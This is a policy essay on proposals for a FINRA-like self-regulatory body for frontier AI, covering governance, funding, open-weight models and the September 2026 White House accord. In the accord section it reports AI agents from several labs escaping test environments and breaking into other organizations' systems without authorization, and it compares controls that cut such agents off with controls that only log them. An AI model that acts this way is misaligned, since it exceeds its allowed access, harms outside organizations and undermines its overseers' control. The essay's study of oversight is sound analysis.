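Independent governors also have a veto, so the industry could not put an ally in an independent seat without their agreement. But it could keep independent seats empty, which would increase its share of the board. Suppose two of the 12 independent seats on the larger board opened each year and the industry governors rejected every candidate. The industry could keep its own ten seats full because the members elect those governors. Each side would have ten governors after one year, and the industry would have a majority of ten to eight after two. The supervisor could not fill the empty seats, since Thomas lets it veto candidates but not appoint them.

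FINRA's rule that governors stay until a successor qualifies would prevent this, but a nominating committee tired of rejections might still quietly stop proposing people like the prosecutor.

Industry governors would not always vote together, because their companies compete, but some of those companies own parts of one another. Suppose the five founders were Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Google and Microsoft have agreed to invest in Anthropic, and those three companies would have enough votes to block a candidate. Thomas lists "cross-ownership voting blocs" among the dangers that independent governors should guard against, but his rule would let such a bloc veto candidates for those governorships.

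Thomas wants governors whom the whole industry respects, which is sensible because companies cooperate more readily with people they trust. A two-thirds vote of all sitting governors would achieve much of this with a weaker veto. On the smaller board, a candidate would need eight of 11 votes, so the prosecutor would have won. On the larger board, a candidate would need 14 of 21 votes, which could come from all 11 independent governors and three of the industry's ten.

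### Money from computing providers

Thomas's levy on computing providers weakens the first premise, because no developer could threaten to stop paying, but it does not affect the fourth. If five developers split the pay of the body's engineers, as estimated earlier, each would owe $40 million a year, about a third of what a month's delay might cost Anthropic. A developer would have a strong reason to pressure the regulator over a launch date, whoever paid its staff.

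Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with credit ratings before the 2008 crisis is weaker for a compulsory body than for a voluntary one. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to please their customers. A developer would have no alternative if only one body could approve its model. During Hassabis's voluntary stage, when the body would have no levy, a developer could leave if it disliked the body's decisions.

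Developers could protect a voluntary body by paying several years in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, by putting money into an irrevocable trust. The board could then rule against Meta without losing its budget, but it would need more money from Meta once the trust ran out.

### Whether a few developers would police one another

Thomas expects members to want their rivals scrutinized. He also expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has more than 3,000. The smaller membership should help his argument in one way, because an AI developer could gain many customers if a rival's launch were delayed. A broker gains almost nothing when FINRA punishes one of its thousands of competitors, so FINRA relies on its staff to find violations.

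But a small group of companies can also retaliate. Suppose there are five developers, and a complaint delays one company's launch by a month. That company loses $60 million in sales. Each of its four rivals gains $10 million, and the customers who account for the other $20 million wait. If every launch draws a complaint, each company gains $40 million from its rivals' delays but loses $60 million from its own, so all five would be $20 million better off if nobody complained. Five companies could reach such a truce without discussing it because each would notice if another broke it, which would not be possible among thousands of brokers.

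NASD's history shows that a truce of this kind is possible, since its market makers harassed dealers who undercut the usual prices. But technology companies do report on each other. Amazon, which builds its own models, and at least five other companies contacted officials about the Fable 5 affair. That case is a weak argument for such reporting, though, because less capable models could find the same flaws.

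An AI body would therefore need to check complaints itself and keep their sources secret. It might learn more from developers' employees, who know about unreleased models that rivals have never seen. Thomas wants strong whistleblower protections partly for this reason. He also points out that outside oversight is easier with few members, because a fraudster like Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers. A small membership is a good reason to expect more from the supervisor, but it does not make members more willing to report one another.

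*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests giving the developers a financial reason to speak up about each other's dangerous models. They would set up a mutual insurer, a company that its customers own, so each of them would lose money if another caused an accident. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. In the example above, keeping quiet about a rival's dangerous model could then cost a developer money. But this would work only for damage that the insurer had to cover, and the worst disasters could cost far more than five companies had put aside.

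### A supervisor that can overrule the body

Thomas's best reply is that a government supervisor could correct the body's mistakes. This reply does not depend on anyone in the industry being impartial. But appeals would alert the supervisor only to models that were wrongly failed, because no company will appeal a decision to pass its own model.

Suppose the body wrongly failed one model and wrongly passed another. The supervisor would hear about the failed model from the developer's lawyers within days, but it might learn about the wrongly passed one from the news. Over time, the body's staff would notice that they got into trouble only for failing models.

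Thomas would let the supervisor enforce the rules directly and punish the body for neglecting its duties, but the supervisor would first have to discover the neglect. It could repeat the tests on a few randomly chosen approved models each year. It could also let the body's examiners report to it when their managers overruled them.

The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September would have had no supervisor, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body would write the benchmarks for deciding which models needed evaluation. It also relays doubts from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organization. The conflict-of-interest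 objection applies more strongly to this plan than to Thomas's, because the companies would control more and nobody in government could overrule them.

### Conflicts in the alternatives

Thomas argues that every form of regulation risks capture, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby in private. He thinks an SRO would replace that lobbying with a formal, public process. The process would more likely supplement private lobbying, since companies that joined an SRO could still lobby Congress or the White House.

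A government agency could operate without funding from developers. Federal criminal law also bars government officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, whereas Congress would have to write such a rule for a private body. But the agency's political appointees would work for a president, who also has interests. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that both financial and political incentives were pushing executives and officials toward faster development.

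The Trump administration was close to parts of the industry. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips run most AI systems, was an informal adviser to the president. According to eNCA, Trump phoned Huang on September 14 while he was on stage at a conference, and Huang thanked the president for "seeing through" the warnings about AI. In a June letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Warren had asked for a hearing with Bessent and Lutnick about the administration's "failure to meaningfully oversee" AI companies. Warren is a Democrat who often criticizes Trump, but she is also critical of FINRA.

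Even if AI companies do not fund CAISI, it is likely to depend on them for expertise because its head changes so often. Kahn writes that the administration replaced Collin Burns as head because he had once worked for Anthropic. That removed a possible conflict of interest, but also someone who knew a frontier lab from the inside. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and nobody gave a reason.

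In December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) called on Congress in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* to create a new expert agency instead of relying on laws written for other industries. The agency would have a clearer job than existing ones, but after *Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss its head for failing a friend's model or passing an opponent's.

Developers that can choose their private auditors can look for lenient ones. The Cato Institute acknowledges this risk in its essay on competing evaluators and suggests a common minimum standard, audits of one evaluator by another, and public measures of how well each performs. Gadinis's standards board would be funded by the industry but independent of it. Its standard would mostly cover procedures that companies already have, which he argues the European Union's AI Act copied almost intact, so the board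 could still overlook what the companies overlook.

| Who decides | Main source of bias | Likely mistake | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Profit from an early release | Releases a dangerous model | Outside tests with published results |
| FINRA-like body | Developers' money, votes and experts | Easy on members, hard on outsiders | Supervisor that rechecks approvals |
| Agency under political appointees | The president's interests and allies | Favors or punishes particular companies | Written reasons and court review |
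| Competing auditors | Developers that choose and pay them | Passes models to keep customers | Random assignment |
| Independent standards board | Reliance on companies' existing practices | Overlooks dangers the companies missed | Members with experience in other fields |

A private body and a political supervisor would have different biases, which is an argument for requiring both to approve a release. If each wrongly passed one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one dangerous model in 100 would get past both. The supervisor would need to run some tests of its own, because if it only read the body's test report, it would be likely to repeat the body's mistakes. Developers would also have more safe models blocked. If each reviewer wrongly blocked one safe model in ten, again with unrelated mistakes, together they would block 19 in 100.

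## Foreign models, open-weight models and small developers

The Beijing company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model at almost the same time as Bloomberg reported the Treasury plan. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) dates the launch to Thursday, July 16, while Bloomberg dated it to Friday, probably because of the time difference. In blind tests of website coding, K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which the US government had restricted in June. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison of text answers and cost 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on July 27, which would let anyone with enough computers run it.

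David Sacks used K3 to argue against approval rules. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, adding that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down." He also blamed bans on new data centers and the guardrails that American companies put on their models (Nusca, 2026, *What will the White House do about China’s new open weight AI*). Sriram Krishnan, by then a former White House adviser, was less confrontational and sided with the investor Bill Gurley, who wanted to "let the free market work." Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg columnist who thought China's progress could be a "gift" to American AI companies because it strengthened their case against regulation.

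Sacks was right that a Chinese laboratory would not wait for an American regulator. Whether American companies would lose their lead by waiting depends on how long that lead is.

### The lead and the 30-day wait

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. K3 was 95 days behind by this measure, so it had not erased the American lead. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Counted to December 3 instead, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Earlier in the year, the research group Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months using a different index.

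K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1. If a 30-day review had delayed Fable 5.1 until October 1, its lead would have been 34 days instead of 64. That is a large loss, but even if every American model came out 30 days late, the loss would stay at 30 days rather than grow with each release.

The loss might be smaller. Developers already spend some time testing models before launch, and part of the review could overlap with that testing. Chinese developers may also learn from American models once those models are public. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, writes that Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts in October to extract its models' abilities through large numbers of requests, a practice called distillation. A later American release would delay Chinese companies too, to the extent that they depend on distillation.

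Open-weight models appear to be further behind closed models in hacking skills. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for two older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two papers used different tests and models, so their estimates do not show that the gap widened again.

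The lag between closed and open-weight models would also limit what the new body could achieve. If it kept a closed model with dangerous hacking skills off the market, an open-weight model with similar skills might appear about half a year later. The delay would give banks and software companies valuable time to fix security flaws, but the danger would return unless the body could also act on open-weight models.

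### Why membership gives so little control

Brokers need FINRA membership to trade with the American public, but Americans can use Moonshot's models even if the company sells nothing in the United States. Three days after K3's launch, demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's computers and the company stopped taking new subscriptions, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Publishing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own machines. Those copies would still work if an American regulator barred Moonshot from the market.

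Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, if it has any. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

The voluntary framework that grew out of Trump's June 2 order did not deal with this problem. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempted open-weight models when the White House described it to technology companies on August 4. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on American coverage, adds that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. Open-weight models might face review later if their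 abilities jumped.

Review before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed model of the same ability, because nobody can withdraw published weights. Officials had a reason to start with the most capable models, which were closed, but Hassabis's plan would at least have covered both open and closed models.

### Four proposed remedies

Thomas would allow a foreign model in the United States only if it met the rules for American ones. Because the makers of open-weight models have no incentive to comply, he would make the American companies that offer or use those models responsible for compliance. His longer-term remedy, mutual recognition, comes from Google.

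| Remedy | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on cloud hosts and resellers | American companies that provide access to foreign models | People who run a model on their own machines or through a host abroad |
| Registry of cleared open-weight models | Businesses that want to stay within the law | Anyone willing to use an unlisted model |
| Attestation by deployers | Companies that put a model into use, including modified versions | Users who lie or never file one |
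| Mutual recognition | Developers in countries whose tests Washington trusts | Chinese developers, unless the two governments accept each other's tests |

#### Hosts and resellers

A foreign company with a closed model has to keep it on computers that it or a partner controls, so regulators have a company to regulate. Under Thomas's plan, Congress would bar American hosts, resellers and deployers from providing such a model until the self-regulatory organization had certified the version they offered. He admits that a determined user could get around the ban, but expects it to cover most business use, which he says accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk.

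He is probably right about the volume. His claim about risk is weaker for cyberattacks, because a criminal can download the weights and has no reason to rent the model from a company that obeys the rules. The duties on hosts would do more to prevent accidents at ordinary businesses than to stop cyberattacks.

#### The registry and the attestation

The government supervisor would keep a registry of open-weight models and test them at public expense, so that a hundred companies would not each have to pay for the same test. A company whose chosen model failed could propose a fix and pay for a retest.

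An examiner can test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, because the weights are public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities on September 17. But waiting for the tests would delay American businesses. If the supervisor had started testing K3 on July 27 and taken 30 days, they could not have deployed it until August 26, while attackers and foreign competitors already had it.

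Modified models are also hard to identify with a registry. A cloud host could recognize a listed model by the digital fingerprint of its files, but if a customer trained the model further, even slightly, the fingerprint would change. Thomas would make the deployer attest, under penalty, that it had not trained the model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous abilities. But further training can weaken safeguards by accident, so a company could attest honestly to its intentions and still be running an unsafe model. A stricter attestation about the model's behavior would catch this, but every deployer would then need to run its own tests.

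#### Mutual recognition

Google's paper mainly describes what mutual recognition would do for models verified in America, and proposes no specific rules for open-weight models. Thomas describes a more reciprocal system, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. He considers this the durable solution.

Britain would be an obvious testing partner, since its AI Security Institute already tests American models. China, which produces the leading open-weight models, would be the hardest partner, because Washington would have to rely on Chinese tests that its own experts might not be able to inspect. Even allies would need a common minimum standard, or a developer could move to the country with the easiest test.

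### The fear of a hidden ban

Thomas's registry would make it illegal to deploy any foreign open-weight model not on the list, so a supervisor could block Chinese models without announcing a ban, by never testing them. American companies that used those models had some reason to worry about this. Hess reported that in late August, when the draft order for the new body had stalled, the administration was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite an outcry from Nvidia and other technology companies. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article relaying Axios, describes milder options that officials had discussed in July, including limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings.

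The government arguably did not need a new body for this. The same article reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would effectively have blocked American access to their technology without a license. But a registry would be fairer than a blacklist, because it would give Chinese models a way to qualify.

That answer works only if the registry's rules are sound. The supervisor would need a deadline for each test, a duty to give reasons that a court could review, and a standard that an open-weight model could meet. If an American model and a Chinese open-weight model were equally good at hacking, the American model could pass because its developer blocks dangerous requests, while the Chinese model would fail because anyone could remove the same block. The difference in risk would be real, but the result would look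 like protectionism. An American open-weight model should fail for the same reason, and publishing the results for both countries' models would help show whether the supervisor was consistent.

No general ban followed that fall. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), whose September edition argues for open models, reported that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". By mid-October, Zhou found, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. In November, officials were discussing a lighter measure. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash to disclose their use of Chinese models. A supervisor would know from these disclosures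 which models to test first, though disclosure would not make any model safer.

### What the rules would mean for small developers

A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt almost every small developer from membership. As a rough estimate, if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run at the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Universities and startups that adapt existing models spend far less.

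Most of the projects that open-source advocates praise also fall below the threshold. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cited a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for the Māori language and a national model that a Swiss consortium trained on public supercomputers. "None of them asked permission," he wrote. With a threshold this high, such projects probably would not need permission under the plan either. Krikorian was defending open AI in general, and neither startups nor open-source groups appear to have said much in public about the Treasury plan. The sharpest complaint from a smaller developer came from Aidan Gomez, who charged in September that the big American labs were forming a cartel.

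A company can stay below the threshold and still have to follow the rules for deployers. A ten-person business that ran Kimi K3 for law firms would have to use a registered version and sign the attestation, but would have no vote in the industry body. Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the board, which would give such companies a voice. Thomas would instead have the government supervisor write the open-weight rules, which would protect small deployers from rules written by closed developers, some of whose staff dislike open weights. Krywko reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

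#### What compliance might cost

There seems to be no independent estimate of what membership would cost a startup. Thomas expects the cost to be small compared with that of training, but it would depend heavily on how the body is funded. A startup that had spent $140 million on a training run would owe about $33 million a year, nearly a quarter of that amount, if it and five large developers equally split the $200 million annual cost of the body's engineers. Under a 0.2 percent levy on computing, it would owe about $280,000 for that run.

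The startup would also need its own staff to prepare for tests and audits. Ten specialists at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, or 7 percent of the cost of its training run. For a developer that spent $2 billion on training, the same ten would cost half a percent of that amount. Thomas's claim is true of the largest companies but doubtful for one that has just crossed the threshold.

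#### What a month's wait might cost

If every developer waits equally long for review, they launch in the order they finished, but a startup that fails its first review can lose its lead. Suppose a startup finishes a model on June 1 and a large rival finishes a slightly better one on June 20. If both pass a 30-day review, they launch on July 1 and July 20, and the startup keeps its 19-day lead. But if the startup fails on a point that an experienced company would have known to fix, and needs a second 30-day review, it launches on July 31, 11 days after its rival.

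A large company can keep selling its older models during a review, but a startup may have nothing else to sell. If the startup spends $15 million a month, a second review lasting a month costs it $15 million before it has earned anything from the model. Retesting only the part that the model failed would reduce this cost without lowering the standard. It would not help the startup compete with an open-weight developer from abroad, which could reach customers outside the United States without waiting for a review.

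## The September 2026 accord and what became of the plan

On September 14, with the draft order for a new regulator stalled, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Two days earlier, the heads of the largest AI labs had endorsed slower development. Gadinis read the post as a warning that any federal regulator would now answer to the president anyway, and he thought people in Washington and at the labs were wrong to see it as an obstacle to regulation.

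The post is also a fair description of what the government had done in June, when officials restricted two companies' models without a published standard. A developer cannot know in advance what will satisfy such a guardrail, and the guardrail works only as well as the president's information about the model.

Doing nothing was politically risky, however. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and the midterm elections were on November 3. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20. In it, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. A voluntary agreement let Trump respond to these worries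 without creating a regulator.

### What the companies signed

On September 29, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House, then took questions on the driveway for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him. That evening he posted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred term for AI. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

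Six executives signed it with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
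2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

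The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The signatories committed to the steps in the accord whether or not those steps later become "laws and regulations".

The accord goes further than Hassabis's plan in one respect, because its controls apply while a company is still training a model. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents too. A review that looked only at models about to go on sale could have missed all of these incidents.

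It is less clear how much the companies had to change. They were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by NPR. According to Gadinis, METR had spent a month that spring with unreleased models at four labs at once, so several developers already had experience with outside evaluators. The board committee may have been newer to some of them.

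### The resemblance to financial auditing

American public companies have had a similar arrangement for their accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. Managers assess their own financial controls, an outside auditor checks those controls at larger companies, and a committee of independent directors oversees the auditor. Enron's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a strong reason to keep its client happy, because Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000.

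Congress responded by limiting the other work that auditors could do for their clients and by setting up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect them. The accord has the auditor and the board committee but nothing comparable to these two protections. Avani Desai pointed to part of this gap in November when she asked, in *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026), who audits the AI auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would probably gain from stricter requirements for auditors. Her question is still a good one because the accord's four steps do not stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor.

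The independence of the committee of directors depends on who can replace its members. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and could remove directors who held up a model he wanted to release. At OpenAI, the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had the legal power to do so, but he returned within five days and most of them left.

### "Morally binding"

The accord created no new legal requirements, but Trump told reporters that it would be "morally binding" and called it "almost like a constitution, in a way." Amodei, a signatory who stood with him, said the technology had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion", which suggests he did not think the accord had settled the matter.

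A company that broke the accord could still face legal action. The FTC could sue a company that advertised outside audits it never had. California could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer wrote the accord's audit into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53 and then skipped the audit. But a developer can avoid most of this risk by promising little in public.

Experts disagreed about relying on the companies to police themselves. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of placing "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to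 the race between developers. Narayanan's argument is a good reason to let each company design its own controls, but not to make having controls optional.

### The order on terminology

Trump also signed an executive order that day, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and Reuters reported that Trump had directed agencies to use "super intelligence" instead. It is not the order that had circulated in August, which was for a new regulator.

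The new term does not change any agency's powers, because the president cannot rewrite the definitions in statutes. But it could cause confusion. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, while federal agencies would use almost the same word for ordinary software that sorts applications or answers the phone.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the driveway, Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Five days later, on October 4, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force was to coordinate federal work on AI and report to Trump and Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

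The other members include FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, also lists the defense secretary and David Sacks, and says Ferguson and Clayton head the group together.

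That makes eight people, close to the ten Trump had mentioned, so the Force is probably the committee he had in mind. But its announced job is different. Trump wrote that it would ensure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect the interests of all Americans. It would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Its published duties do not include reading the companies' audits or checking that they had hired auditors.

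Seven of the eight are federal officials, and the eighth, Sacks, is a former one with close ties to the president. None would be independent in the way Thomas wanted a regulator's board to be. Trump had also signed the accord, so the officials overseeing it would be working for one of its parties. The administration had financial ties to some of the other parties. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. A regulator's independent governor could not have taken that money, though the donation does not show that OpenAI would get lenient treatment.

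#### Clayton, Bessent and Sacks

Clayton is an interesting choice for anyone hoping to revive the FINRA idea because he used to chair the SEC, as Combs (2026) notes in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*. In 2019, during his 2017 to 2020 term, the SEC adopted a new standard for how brokers must treat retail customers, and FINRA does much of the checking that brokers comply. Clayton therefore knows from experience how a government agency can set a rule and leave most of the examining to a private body. As director of national intelligence, he also coordinates the agencies that know most about foreign hackers, which would help with classified tests.

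His background is not evidence that he supports a FINRA for AI. The Force also includes Bessent and Sacks. It has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is February 1, 2027. Bessent and Sacks had disagreed about the federal government's responsibilities, so the report could revive the plan or end it.

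### The accord compared with FINRA

| Feature | FINRA | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules | One rulebook, subject to SEC approval | Four shared steps, with standards to follow from company meetings |
| Compulsory membership | Yes, for most firms that trade securities with the public | No |
| Outside tester | FINRA's own examiners | An external auditor or evaluator of each company's controls |
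| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | None |
| Public reporting | Brokers' disciplinary records are online | Auditors report to a committee of the company's board |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None in the four steps |

#### Rules and auditors

The lack of common rules weakens the audits. Suppose one company's controls disconnect an AI agent as soon as it tries to leave a test network, while another's only record the attempt for someone to read later. An auditor could find that both systems work as designed, even though the second would let the agent attack a hospital before anyone noticed. Twelve days before the accord, Gadinis wrote that California had just registered inspectors for AI companies and asked, "But what are they inspecting against?"

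The companies' regular meetings could eventually lead to shared standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning their own standards body that month, which might start by the end of the year. If the accord's auditors adopted its standards, the industry would have a shared rulebook and outside inspectors, two of the main parts of an SRO. But no government agency could reject a standard that was too weak.

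Meetings between rivals also carry an antitrust risk. Subscribers had filed their lawsuit over an alleged slowdown 11 days before the signing. The president's signature probably would not protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise gasoline prices and gone along with it, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Ferguson's place on the Force might help the companies get guidance on what they can safely discuss, although he had been suspicious of their requests for an exemption.

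#### Releases and penalties

Under the accord, a company could release a model despite a bad report from its auditor. The auditor reports problems to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes them, but the four steps set no deadline. If an auditor found on October 20 that a filter for biological weapons questions was failing, the company could still launch the model as planned on October 31 and repair the filter in November. Under Thomas's plan, a model that failed the body's tests could not go on sale until it passed.

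Companies sometimes hold back models without being ordered to. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said that pacing its progress sometimes meant "not training a model". This is evidence that voluntary restraint can work, but the decision was OpenAI's, and a competitor with the same doubts would have been free to launch.

#### Who is outside the accord

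The six signatories include Nvidia, which trains some models but is much better known for its chips. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them, though both build their own models. Membership seems to have depended more on who was at the White House than on a threshold like the one Thomas proposed. The accord also does not address Moonshot and other Chinese developers, whose models an American registry would at least have tested.

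#### What the public would learn

Under the accord, auditors send their reports to the audited company's own directors. This might make employees and auditors more candid, but it would keep outsiders from comparing companies or noticing if every audit was positive. A short public summary of each audit, with the auditor's name, the models examined and the number of unresolved problems, would reveal few secrets and make lazy auditors easier to spot.

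### The case that it was a first step

People who see the accord as a beginning can point to its sentence about laws and regulations. Trump and six of the industry's most powerful executives signed a text that accepts outside audits and allows for making them compulsory. It would be awkward for any of the executives' companies to tell Congress later that such audits are unworkable. The audits would also give independent evaluators experience and income, which might help them keep staff who would otherwise go to the labs.

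A voluntary system could become the basis for a compulsory one. There is some precedent for this if Gadinis is right that the European Union's AI Act copied companies' own procedures. Illinois has already gone part of the way by requiring audits.

This history gives less support to the idea that a FINRA-like body would follow. If Congress turned the accord's four steps into law word for word, developers would have to hire auditors and set up board committees, but they would not have to join an organization or submit a model for testing before release. The accord could therefore be a first step toward compulsory audits, which are closer to what Gadinis wants than to what Bessent, Thomas or Hassabis proposed.

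The accord also has no date for moving to the next stage, and the histories of FINRA and NERC suggest that the wait could last decades.

### The case that it displaced a regulator

The administration did not present the accord as temporary. On the day he signed it, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI's development or support calls for guardrails. He said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

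The United States and China had agreed the week before, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Bessent had reportedly hoped for a shared framework, but Trump said he had not wanted to do more, "because we're leading." He saw the AI race as having no second place, so he was unlikely to want either a strict regulator or a broad agreement with China.

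The draft order stalled a month before the accord, so the accord cannot be the reason. But it may have made a revival less likely, because officials could cite it when voters or senators asked what the administration was doing about AI safety. The companies also benefited, because they could show that they had accepted oversight without giving anyone the power to delay a launch.

Even so, the August draft would also have depended on the developers' consent unless Congress acted, so critics can easily exaggerate what the country lost. The main loss was an organization with its own staff and common tests, which might have gained legal powers later. A private auditor who works for one company at a time cannot easily compare developers or build a test that all of them must take.

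The accord looks more like a substitute for the Treasury plan than a first stage of it. Even a voluntary version of the plan would have created an institution that Congress could strengthen, whereas the accord left nearly all of the work to the companies.

### The plan in December 2026

In early December 2026 the draft order for a self-regulatory organization still appears to have been unsigned. It is unclear whether any company had started an outside audit because of the accord, or whether the Force had asked to see the results of one. Hassabis had hoped that a standards body would be operating by the end of the year, but this was very unlikely, except perhaps in the form of the companies' own group.

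Congress had little time left, because bills that did not pass before the new Congress met in early January would expire and have to be reintroduced. The New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on January 1, so for the time being the signatories' binding duties would come mostly from the states.

The Force's report is the most obvious opportunity to revive the plan. Clayton could start from the administration's existing draft order and the detailed design Thomas has published. If the report recommended an SRO, Trump could use an order to encourage a voluntary body within weeks. He would also have to decide whether to ask Congress for compulsory membership, which would mean supporting the kind of guardrail he rejected in September.
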